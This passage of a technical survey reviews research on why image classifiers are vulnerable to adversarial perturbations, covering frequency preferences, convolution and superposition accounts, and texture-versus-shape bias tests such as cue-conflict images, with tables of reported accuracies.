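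They suggest that steering changes which frequencies a network relies on but not what it extracts from them. As evidence, they compared how networks and human brains group 1,000 photographs by similarity. The steered networks grouped the photographs much as the standard network did, while the brain-aligned networks grouped them more like the brain than the standard network did.

Phase scrambling leaves the strength of every wave unchanged, so a texture recognisable by those strengths stays predictive even in a scrambled band. The training may therefore have discouraged reliance on high-frequency outlines more than reliance on faint grain.

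### Correlation and cause

Across large collections of networks, a preference for low frequencies correlates with adversarial robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this preference as the accuracy a network retains on low-pass images, averaged over four cutoffs. It correlated with accuracy under PGD across their 48 networks, which all had the same architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain the correlation. But the most robust networks were all adversarially trained. Within that group, robustness rose with the preference for low frequencies up to a point, then declined.

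The simplest explanation is that adversarial training causes both robustness and reliance on low frequencies. It penalises reliance on any pattern that an attacker can cancel with a perturbation of the allowed size, whatever the pattern's frequency. In CIFAR-10 many of those patterns are fine and faint, so a network that stops using them relies more on lower frequencies. Blurring the training images also shifts the network towards lower frequencies, but the network can still use any fragile pattern that survives the blur.

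Many non-robust features survive when a network is trained to rely on low frequencies. The low-pass CIFAR-10 network of Huang, Lin and colleagues reached 92% on clean images while using little information above eight cycles, and perturbations at those same low frequencies defeated it almost completely. The patterns it used were therefore predictive and easy to reverse, as Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature requires. Some of the damage may have come from weaknesses specific to that network rather than from non-robust features. Training a network on images perturbed at low frequencies toward the next class, and relabelled as that class, would separate the two causes.

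Attacks do harm at low frequencies even when they aren't aimed there. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks in the ordinary way, then removed all but the 256 lowest-frequency waves from the images. A standard network then classified 50.7% of the clean images and 32.2% of the attacked ones correctly. An adversarially trained network classified 77.4% and 52.5% correctly, and its accuracy on attacked images was almost the same with a much milder filter. Nearly all of the perturbation that still fooled the robust network was in the lowest-frequency quarter of the waves.

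## High-frequency vulnerability that comes from the network

In the patch model, an attacker succeeds by changing features in the data. But a perturbation's spectrum also depends on the network under attack, so some of its high-frequency power might not match any useful detail in photographs. Researchers have looked for the source of that power in convolutional layers and in the way networks represent many features in few dimensions.

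### How training picks a classifier

A linear classifier with more weights than training images can usually separate the training classes perfectly in infinitely many ways. The optimizer and the layers determine which of these it learns. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines earlier theorems about this choice with a result from robust optimization. Among perfect linear classifiers, the one with the smallest weights tolerates the largest perturbation of the training images, provided weights and perturbations are measured in matching ways. Ordinary gradient descent on a single layer finds the smallest weights by ℓ2 length, which gives the most tolerance to ℓ2 perturbations. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, gives the most tolerance to ℓ∞ perturbations.

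Adding a convolutional layer changes the outcome, even though the network still computes a linear function. A convolution slides one filter across the image, which amounts to multiplying each wave by a number. In a two-layer network, the overall weight w at each frequency is therefore a product of two numbers, u from the filter and v from the final layer. Gradient descent tends to keep the layers' weights small, and the cheapest way to build a product is from two factors of equal size:

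$$\min_{uv = w}\left(|u|^2 + |v|^2\right) = 2|w|$$

The total penalty is thus the sum of the weights' sizes across frequencies, not of their squares, so it favours using a few waves. Faghri and colleagues prove that such a network tolerates the largest possible perturbation when the size limit applies separately to each of the perturbation's Fourier coefficients.

Suppose every image of one class contains wave A with strength 1 and wave B with strength 0.8, and the other class has both waves reversed. The single-layer network gives the waves weights of 0.61 and 0.49, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 1.28 to reach its decision boundary. The convolutional network uses only wave A, so an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough. If the budget instead limits the change to each wave separately, the attacker must change both waves by 0.91 to reach the single-layer network's boundary, or wave A by 1 to reach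 the convolutional network's. Although the data are identical, the best ℓ2 attack on the single-layer network changes both waves, while the best one on the convolutional network changes only wave A.

Faghri and colleagues point out that the theorem does not distinguish low frequencies from high ones. The strongest waves in photographs are at low frequencies, so a preference for a few strong waves would, if anything, favour low frequencies.

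### Short filters

The theorem assumes filters as wide as the image, but most real filters are only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that this difference creates the high-frequency bias. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. They conclude that shrinking a linear network's filters moves its weight towards high frequencies.

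The principle supports only the weaker conclusion that short filters make a broad spectrum likely, which looks high-frequency compared with the spectrum of a photograph. A short filter cannot be confined to high frequencies either. For example, a one-dimensional filter with weights 1, 2 and 1 covers three pixels and has 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range. Two such filters in a row have more than 98% there.

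The experiments are better evidence. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD at 8/255. They also added a faint class-specific pattern to every training and test image and measured how well linear networks could use it. The pattern was confined to low, middle or high frequencies. Without it, these networks classify about 41% of images correctly. The table shows accuracy with the pattern for networks with three hidden layers.

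| Network | Area each unit covers | Same weights at every position? | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whole image | No | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-width convolution | Whole image | Yes | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Locally connected | Small window | No | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Local convolution | Small window | Yes | 100% | 94% | 98% |

Perturbations against the local convolutional networks had the most high-frequency power, especially in the deeper versions. Locally connected networks, which have small windows but no shared weights, showed this bias less strongly, so it seems to require both.

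Without the planted pattern, the fully connected and local convolutional linear networks were equally accurate, at 41%. The convolutional network's extra high-frequency weight did not make it more accurate on clean images, which suggests that the high-frequency part of the perturbation can arise without a matching useful feature in the data. The theorem for linear networks can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, and none can on CIFAR-10. All these networks could in principle reach the same best linear classifier, so the differences probably depend on where training stopped.

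The planted patterns complicate the picture. All the networks received the same high-frequency signal, but only the local convolutional network learned it well. Its bias led it to a real feature of the data. (The experimenters used a different strength for each frequency range, so only comparisons within a column are safe.)

On MNIST, the perturbations did not differ between architectures. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits, and conclude that the bias appears only with suitable data. The results on CIFAR-100 resembled those on CIFAR-10.

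They also trained vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions, to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Perturbations against the transformers had more low-frequency power than perturbations against a ResNet-18 whose training was stopped at similar accuracy. The transformers' only convolution-like step is the first, which applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights shifted the perturbations further toward low frequencies.

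The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against every architecture, so convolution does not explain why adversarial perturbations exist, though it may help explain their frequency content.

### Changing the sensitivity directly

Changing the architecture alters many things at once. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* kept the data and architecture fixed and changed only the training loss. If P_k is the share of the gradient's power at k cycles and N is the image width, the version that favours low frequencies is

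$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

For CIFAR-10, one version of the penalty discourages sensitivity to frequencies above about five cycles. Other versions favour sensitivity to middle or high frequencies. The spectra of PGD perturbations changed with the penalty. Perturbations against a network trained to be sensitive to middle frequencies, for example, had most of their power at those frequencies.

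A standard ResNet-50 classified 94.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.1% for the low-frequency version, 90.6% for the middle-frequency version and 93.5% for the high-frequency version. Photographs therefore contain enough information for a network to do well while being sensitive mainly to any one of these ranges. The penalty limits each range's share of the gradient but not the gradient's total size, so a network can remain just as fragile in the range it still uses.

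The same study gives a reason to doubt that convolution is the main cause of high-frequency vulnerability on larger images. On ImageNet, a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of a convolutional ResNet-18 tapered off at high frequencies. This is the reverse of what Ortega Caro and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Features that share dimensions

A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can still store 100 features if most of them are absent from any given input, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i (of length 1), the layer's reading of feature j is

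$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The network's reading of one feature includes the summed interference from the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the interference is small and the network can suppress it with a threshold. An attacker can slightly activate many features, choosing the sign of each so that they all push the reading in the same direction.

Suppose a network represents 100 features as directions spread evenly through 20 dimensions, each overlapping every other by about 0.2. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can raise the network's reading of one feature by about 2.1, compared with 0.1 if the directions didn't overlap. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, overlap increases the attacker's maximum effect only from 0.1 to about 0.22. The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a neuron responds very slightly to every pattern, create a similar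 weakness.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on the kind of small network that Elimadi later used, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In the pair of networks whose overlaps they plotted, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

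Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why adversarial perturbations look like high-frequency noise. In their account, an attack combines many features that share only their overlap with the target. That would explain why the perturbations lack visible structure, but not why they are high-frequency, since a sum of smooth patterns is still smooth. Their synthetic features, like Elimadi's, have no spatial frequency.

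Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, worked out which attack interference should produce. In their synthetic task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network squeezes the input through a narrow layer with weights W and then scores each class c with a direction w_c. The ℓ2 perturbation that best raises class t over class s is

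$$\delta \propto W^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

PGD found almost the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. An attack counted as successful only if the correct class stayed the same. None of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that vulnerability requires weak features in the data. The evidence for every class is equally strong in this task, and a wide enough network is robust, so the vulnerability comes only from compression.

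### Interference in image classifiers

Nobody can yet list the true features of a real image network, so tests of superposition in such networks rely on substitutes. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They applied these autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activity more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In another test, PGD raised the average number of active entries for the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

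A robust network might also be easier to rebuild because it discards fine detail, which makes its activity simpler. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to control superposition in real networks, so they could not test whether reducing it makes a network robust.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated the effective number of features from how evenly activity spread across the dictionary. Adversarial training raised this number up to twofold in two-class tasks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many.

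The two sets of results can be compatible if the arrangement of features matters more than their number. Counting features would then not be enough to predict whether a network is vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis themselves found that some small networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. They predicted such side effects from the overlaps between class directions. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The higher correlation is partly a result of the design, because any shift in a two-dimensional layer has to move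 all ten scores together.

Widening the layer hardly improved robustness to PGD at 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues infer that reduced capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. In the same results, accuracy under attack stays low after most of the overlap between class directions has gone, so that overlap is probably not the main cause. Earlier layers may still have plenty of superposition, though. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

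### Telling the accounts apart

The patch model needs neither short filters nor superposition, since every feature has its own slot. Under the architectural account, photographs may contain several usable signals, and the network's layers affect which of them it learns. Under the superposition account, a feature that is robust in one network may be fragile in another that stores it with more overlap with other features, so whether a feature is non-robust depends on the network as well as the data.

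Varying the network's width should distinguish superposition from the patch model. If interference between features causes the vulnerability, a network wide enough to represent all its features separately should be robust. In the patch model, extra width doesn't help, because standard training still favours the weak features.

Attacks that transfer between networks are not decisive evidence of shared weak features, because Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data can also push networks towards the same overlaps. Attacks transferred between their synthetic networks 5% of the time when features were independent and 98% of the time when strong correlations fixed the features' arrangement.

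Relabelling gives stronger evidence for the patch model. In the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network trained on perturbations reached 43.7% accuracy on clean photographs. It should have learned little that helps with such photographs if the perturbations only exploited interference. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere. That could explain some of the result, particularly if the new network arranges its features in a similar way. A harder test would be to make perturbations against a convolutional network, keep only their high-frequency part, and train a fully connected network on it with next-class labels. If that network succeeded on clean photographs, it would show that the fine pattern comes from the data and not only from convolution.

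Data and architecture can also both contribute to this vulnerability, as Ortega Caro et al. and Stevinson et al. say. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks shows that the data matter even when the architecture is fixed. The patch model allows for both influences, since changing the neurons' response function can change whether the weak or the strong feature dominates. To estimate the data's share of a perturbation's spectrum, one could attack several architectures trained on the same photographs. High-frequency power that appears only in the perturbations for one architecture is poor evidence of a non-robust feature in the images.

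## Texture and shape in standard and adversarially trained networks

Li and Li compare their weak features to the textures of cats and elephants. Frequency measurements can't show whether the comparison holds, because a texture can be coarse and a crisp outline contains high frequencies. Researchers have tested texture separately, mostly with images that combine the texture of one class with the shape of another.

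### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known pictures of this kind come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture picture might show only skin or fur. A man-made object's usually showed many copies of the object, such as bottles packed side by side. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly.

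Style transfer then combined an object with a texture. This method adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained network responds to it in two prescribed ways. The layout of the responses has to match the object photograph, and their correlations have to match the texture picture. If F_i(p) is the response of detector i at position p, the correlations are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so G records which patterns occur together but not where. The result is a cue-conflict image, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, showed them briefly to ten people, and asked for one of the 16 categories. The shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

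$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

The formula does not show how often an answer matches neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) later tested a ResNet-50 on these images. The network named the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time. The other 40% of its answers named something else.

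### Where the preference comes from

Convolutional networks learn shapes easily. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with two sets of labels, one for shape and one for texture. In one dataset, each image was a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter.

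The preference for texture seems to come mainly from the training images and how they are altered during training. ImageNet training programs usually crop a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A crop from a photograph of an animal often contains plenty of fur but only part of the outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape bias of their ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

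Other alterations to the training images also raised the shape bias, and combining them raised it further. With colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training, the shape bias reached 62.2%, with an accuracy of 71.1%. Noise had the largest effect of any single alteration, raising the shape bias to 30.7%. Noise hides faint patterns more than strong ones, so some of the standard network's texture answers may have depended on faint detail.

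Geirhos and colleagues changed the data more drastically by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps the large shapes but makes the local texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%.

### What adversarial training changes

If texture were the patch model's weak feature, adversarial training should make a network stop relying on it. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested this with three distortions. Stylising replaces the texture. Saturating pushes every pixel towards black or white, which in their view removes texture and sharpens contours. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces, which breaks up the shape but keeps the texture inside each piece.

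The table shows four of their ResNet-18s on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. The "underfit" network was trained normally, but its clean accuracy was only about that of an adversarially trained network. The last three columns count only images that the network classified correctly before the distortion.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | Stylised | Saturated | Shuffled, 4 × 4 |
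|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| Standard, underfit | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape. Their results support this more strongly on some tests than on others. On stylised images, the most direct test of texture, the adversarially trained networks gained only three to five points over the standard one. The network trained at 1/255 had almost no accuracy under attack at 8/255, yet it gained slightly more than the network trained at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet the gains were larger, from 7.3% to 18.3% and 18.8%, but they were again almost the same for the two budgets.

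An attacker with a budget of 1/255 can't remove visible texture, because it can bring the light and dark parts of a pattern only two brightness steps closer together. Training against that attacker still produced all the improvement on stylised images, so whatever the network stopped using was not visible texture that the attack had erased from the training images.

Accuracy on saturated images rose steadily with the training budget, but saturation is a strange test of texture. It replaces a brightness v between 0 and 1 with

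$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

and the table uses p = 1,024. In a light area this does flatten a faint grain to white. In a mid-grey area it has the opposite effect: pixels four steps above and below the middle become almost pure white and pure black. The network then sees a grain of the highest possible contrast, so its accuracy may depend as much on tolerance of noise as on a preference for shape.

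Shuffling disrupts low frequencies as well as shape. A 4 × 4 grid divides a 224-pixel-wide image into pieces 56 pixels wide. A wave with fewer than four cycles across the image doesn't complete a cycle within one piece, so rearranging the pieces breaks it up. Adversarially trained networks depend heavily on low frequencies, so they would lose accuracy on shuffled images even if they didn't rely especially on shape.

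Adversarial training greatly changed the network's frequency preference in Zhang and Zhu's filtering tests. On low-pass versions of the Caltech photographs, the adversarially trained network scored 71.1% and the standard one 15.8%. On high-pass versions, they scored 3.6% and 16.5%. The two kinds of training differ by 55 points when blur removes fine detail and by a few points when a painting's texture replaces the original, though nobody matched the two distortions for severity.

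### Cue-conflict tests of robust networks

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained three architectures adversarially on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and compared each with its standard version. They measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images. The other figures below are accuracies on distorted versions of photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

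| Test (standard → robust) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26% → 65% | 25% → 66% | 22% → 70% |
| Scrambled patches | 35% → 17% | 50% → 31% | 58% → 34% |
| Stylised | 6% → 9% | 14% → 13% | 11% → 16% |
| Black and white only | 20% → 35% | 43% → 45% | 17% → 54% |
| Silhouettes | 8% → 9% | 10% → 24% | 4% → 22% |

Adversarial training raised the shape bias by about 40 points in AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by 48 in ResNet-50. Results on pictures without normal texture varied much more. The robust ResNet-50 did much better than the standard network on black-and-white pictures and silhouettes, while the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than its standard version on stylised images. A network that tends to classify by shape when both cues are present doesn't always classify well when shape is the only cue.

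The robust networks also still chose the texture in 30% to 35% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. In the patch model, though, adversarial training leaves the weak feature so small that it should almost never outweigh an intact strong one.

Chen and colleagues then used Network Dissection, which gives each unit in a network the label whose human-marked image regions best match where the unit responds. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The increase in texture detectors is evidence against the idea that robustness means giving up texture.

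The researchers switched these units off one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture unit changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, switching off a texture, colour or object unit changed about as many texture answers as shape answers. Chen and colleagues describe the robust units as generalists that detect low-level features. Texture labels can mislead, however. The method labelled one unit in the standard AlexNet "spiralled", but the unit responded to circular things such as car wheels and clock faces, and the network used it for both shape and texture answers.

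These results suggest that robust networks recognise shape partly from simple local patterns that they also use to recognise texture. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet showed a similar shift towards colour and texture units, so the shift isn't specific to adversarial training.

### Do cue-conflict scores measure texture?

Two recent studies question the cue-conflict images themselves. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture pictures, such as a wall of bottles, contain colour and pieces of outline as well as texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

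*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that shape bias, because it is a ratio, can't show whether a network has become better at recognising shape. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. Adversarial training could in principle raise the shape bias just by making the network worse at recognising texture.

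That didn't happen in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where shape answers did become more common. Each network's answer matched one of the cues on between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images. These limits and the percentages imply that the standard ResNet-50 named the shape in at most 16% of all images, and the robust one in at least 39%. The test merges the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16, so it doesn't show whether the networks would have given the same answers with all 1,000 to choose from.

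Kim and colleagues built a benchmark without cue conflicts. Each of its 6,000 images shows either a clean shape, from classes such as clocks and hourglasses, or a clean texture, from classes such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers measured how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its output classes. On the cue-conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a significantly stronger shape bias than the baseline (p = 0.00005). On the new images, there was no significant difference (p = 0.489), and adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to either cue.

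This weakens the claim that adversarial training teaches networks to recognize shapes, but doesn't refute it. Kim and colleagues assumed that adversarial training should have no effect on the preference, and took the null result as a sign that their benchmark works. Their shapes and textures also come from different classes, so a network that is poor at recognizing clocks would seem to prefer texture. At the least, the size of the shift depends heavily on what counts as a texture.

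### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, because texture is more conspicuous, yet still classify ordinary photographs well without it. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. Twenty people did the same test. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid disrupts global shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the photographs to grey.

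| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this dependence may have been mistaken for a texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Modern training recipes more than doubled the accuracy a ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted.

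The comparison is uneven because, by the group's own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal in a photograph, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape signal. If the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape, the network might have lost well over 20% of its accuracy. Shuffling also adds straight seams that ordinary photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the leftover cues and the artifacts.

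Incomplete removal matters less for the patch model, though, because the filter thoroughly removes the patterns that a small perturbation could erase. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average over a window about 12 pixels wide, giving less weight to neighbours of very different brightness. At the group's setting, a neighbour eight steps brighter still gets 99.9% of the weight it would get at equal brightness. Pixel-sized grain that differs from its surroundings by eight steps therefore averages out almost completely, while a strong edge partly survives.

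The ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after this treatment. A standard network in the patch model would have kept almost none, because it barely learns the strong features and fails without the weak ones. So faint fine grain can't be the main evidence the network uses for these photographs.

This inference has limits. The group chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and sorting them into 16 broad categories is easier than sorting them into 1,000. Faint patterns wider than the window, such as a gradual tint, would pass through the filter. The network could still be vulnerable to grain that an attacker adds, even if it can classify pictures without their original grain.

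### Photographs, medical images and views from above

How much a network relies on texture also depends on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. With ordinary photographs, disrupting local shape reduced performance the most, while smoothing the texture or removing colour had little effect. With aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture reduced performance substantially on all five datasets. This makes sense because classes such as farmland and housing look much like textures from above.

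Results varied more for medical images. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately on the tissue images in PathMNIST and on blood cells, but made little difference on images of retinas and skin.

PathMNIST is also one of the datasets where Mouton and colleagues found useful non-robust features. Taken together, the two findings are consistent with those features being either texture or colour, and neither experiment tested whether an attacker could cancel the cue that the other had identified. A network that depends on texture for satellite images and on stain colour for tissue may have different kinds of non-robust features in the two fields.

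### Textures in ordinary photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Burgert and colleagues. They tried to find out which textures photographs already contain, instead of altering the photographs. They first showed 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid", "hairy" and "honeycombed", to a ResNet-50. Texture alone was enough for the network to assign more than 25,000 of these pictures to an object class with over 96% confidence. It associated grids with window screens, for example, and waffled patterns with waffle irons.

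For each photograph, they then compared the network's class probabilities with its typical response to each texture and assigned the photograph the closest match. Across several networks, accuracy was up to 67 percentage points higher on photographs with the usual texture of their class than on the rest. They also tested ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently get wrong. More than 90% of these had a texture other than the usual one for their true class.

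Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method infers the texture from the network's own output. Suppose a ResNet-50 mistakes a snake for a honeycomb. Its output probabilities then resemble those it gives for honeycomb texture, so the method assigns the snake that texture whether or not the snake has it. The method therefore creates part of the link between wrong textures and wrong classifications. In a check, ten graduate students picked the same texture as the method 61% of the time, against 25% by chance. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". If people labelled the textures of all the photographs, one could measure the gap in accuracy without this circularity.

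Even a reliable link would not connect texture to adversarial examples as defined here. The images in ImageNet-A are sometimes called "natural adversarial examples", but nobody has perturbed them, and their misleading textures are plainly visible. Hoak and colleagues leave deliberately constructed attacks and adversarially trained networks to future work.

### Visible texture and the perturbation budget

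Texture has two of the properties that the patch model requires. It is spread over many patches, and it can predict the class on its own. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which process small patches separately and add up the evidence, much as Li and Li's theoretical network does. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. When they trained and tested the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, its top-5 accuracy was 10.0%.

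Most visible texture lacks the third property, weakness. If the light and dark hairs of some fur are fifty brightness steps apart, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can darken the light hairs and lighten the dark ones by eight steps each, which leaves a difference of 34. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget of 3 that Chen and colleagues used in training can do even less. If such fur fills a colour image 224 pixels wide, its pattern has an ℓ2 length of about 38, so this attacker can cancel only about 8% of it. The elephant skin on the cat is just as easy to see, and a network that relies on it is using a texture that no attacker with a normal budget could erase.

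A shape bias of 22% is therefore not evidence that a network relies on non-robust features. Window screens suggest that a strong texture can even be an especially robust cue, because their coarse grids seem to resist small attacks. The robust networks still classified by texture in a third of their cue-conflict answers, which also suggests that texture can be a robust cue.

Adversarial training probably shifts these answers so much because a robust pattern can have a fragile detector. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, and two functions can respond to the same fur. One might measure the broad pattern of hairs, which differ by fifty steps. Another might measure a grain of three or four steps on top of the hairs and amplify it, as the most accurate classifier does with any low-variance signal that carries enough evidence. Both would count as texture in a cue-conflict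 test if style transfer copied the hairs along with the grain, but an attacker could reverse only the second function's response.

This would explain why training against perturbations of 1/255 was enough to change how networks handle stylised images. It would also fit the increase in texture units after adversarial training, if the network replaced detectors of faint grain with detectors of bolder patterns. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but one could flatten every pattern weaker than eight steps in the cue-conflict images and show them to standard and robust networks again. If the standard network's shape bias rose to the level of the robust one, faint grain would account for the difference. If it stayed near 22%, the standard network would be relying on the visible texture.

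### Shape bias without adversarial training

Zhang and Zhu asked whether a network could become robust just by relying more on shape. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet is a good test case because its shape bias of 81% is higher than that of the robust networks in Chen and colleagues' study. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with other ResNet-50s under an attack that takes a single gradient step of 16/255.

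| Training | Clean | Stylised images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 56.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| Shape and texture labels together | 76.9% | 17.4% | 27.4% |
| CutMix + MoEx | 79.0% | 5.0% | 41.0% |

The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was by far the most accurate on stylised images, but it was also by far the least accurate under attack. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of that weakness, because it kept about 9% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the standard network kept 22%. CutMix and MoEx, which both mix training examples, lowered accuracy on stylised images and more than doubled accuracy under attack.

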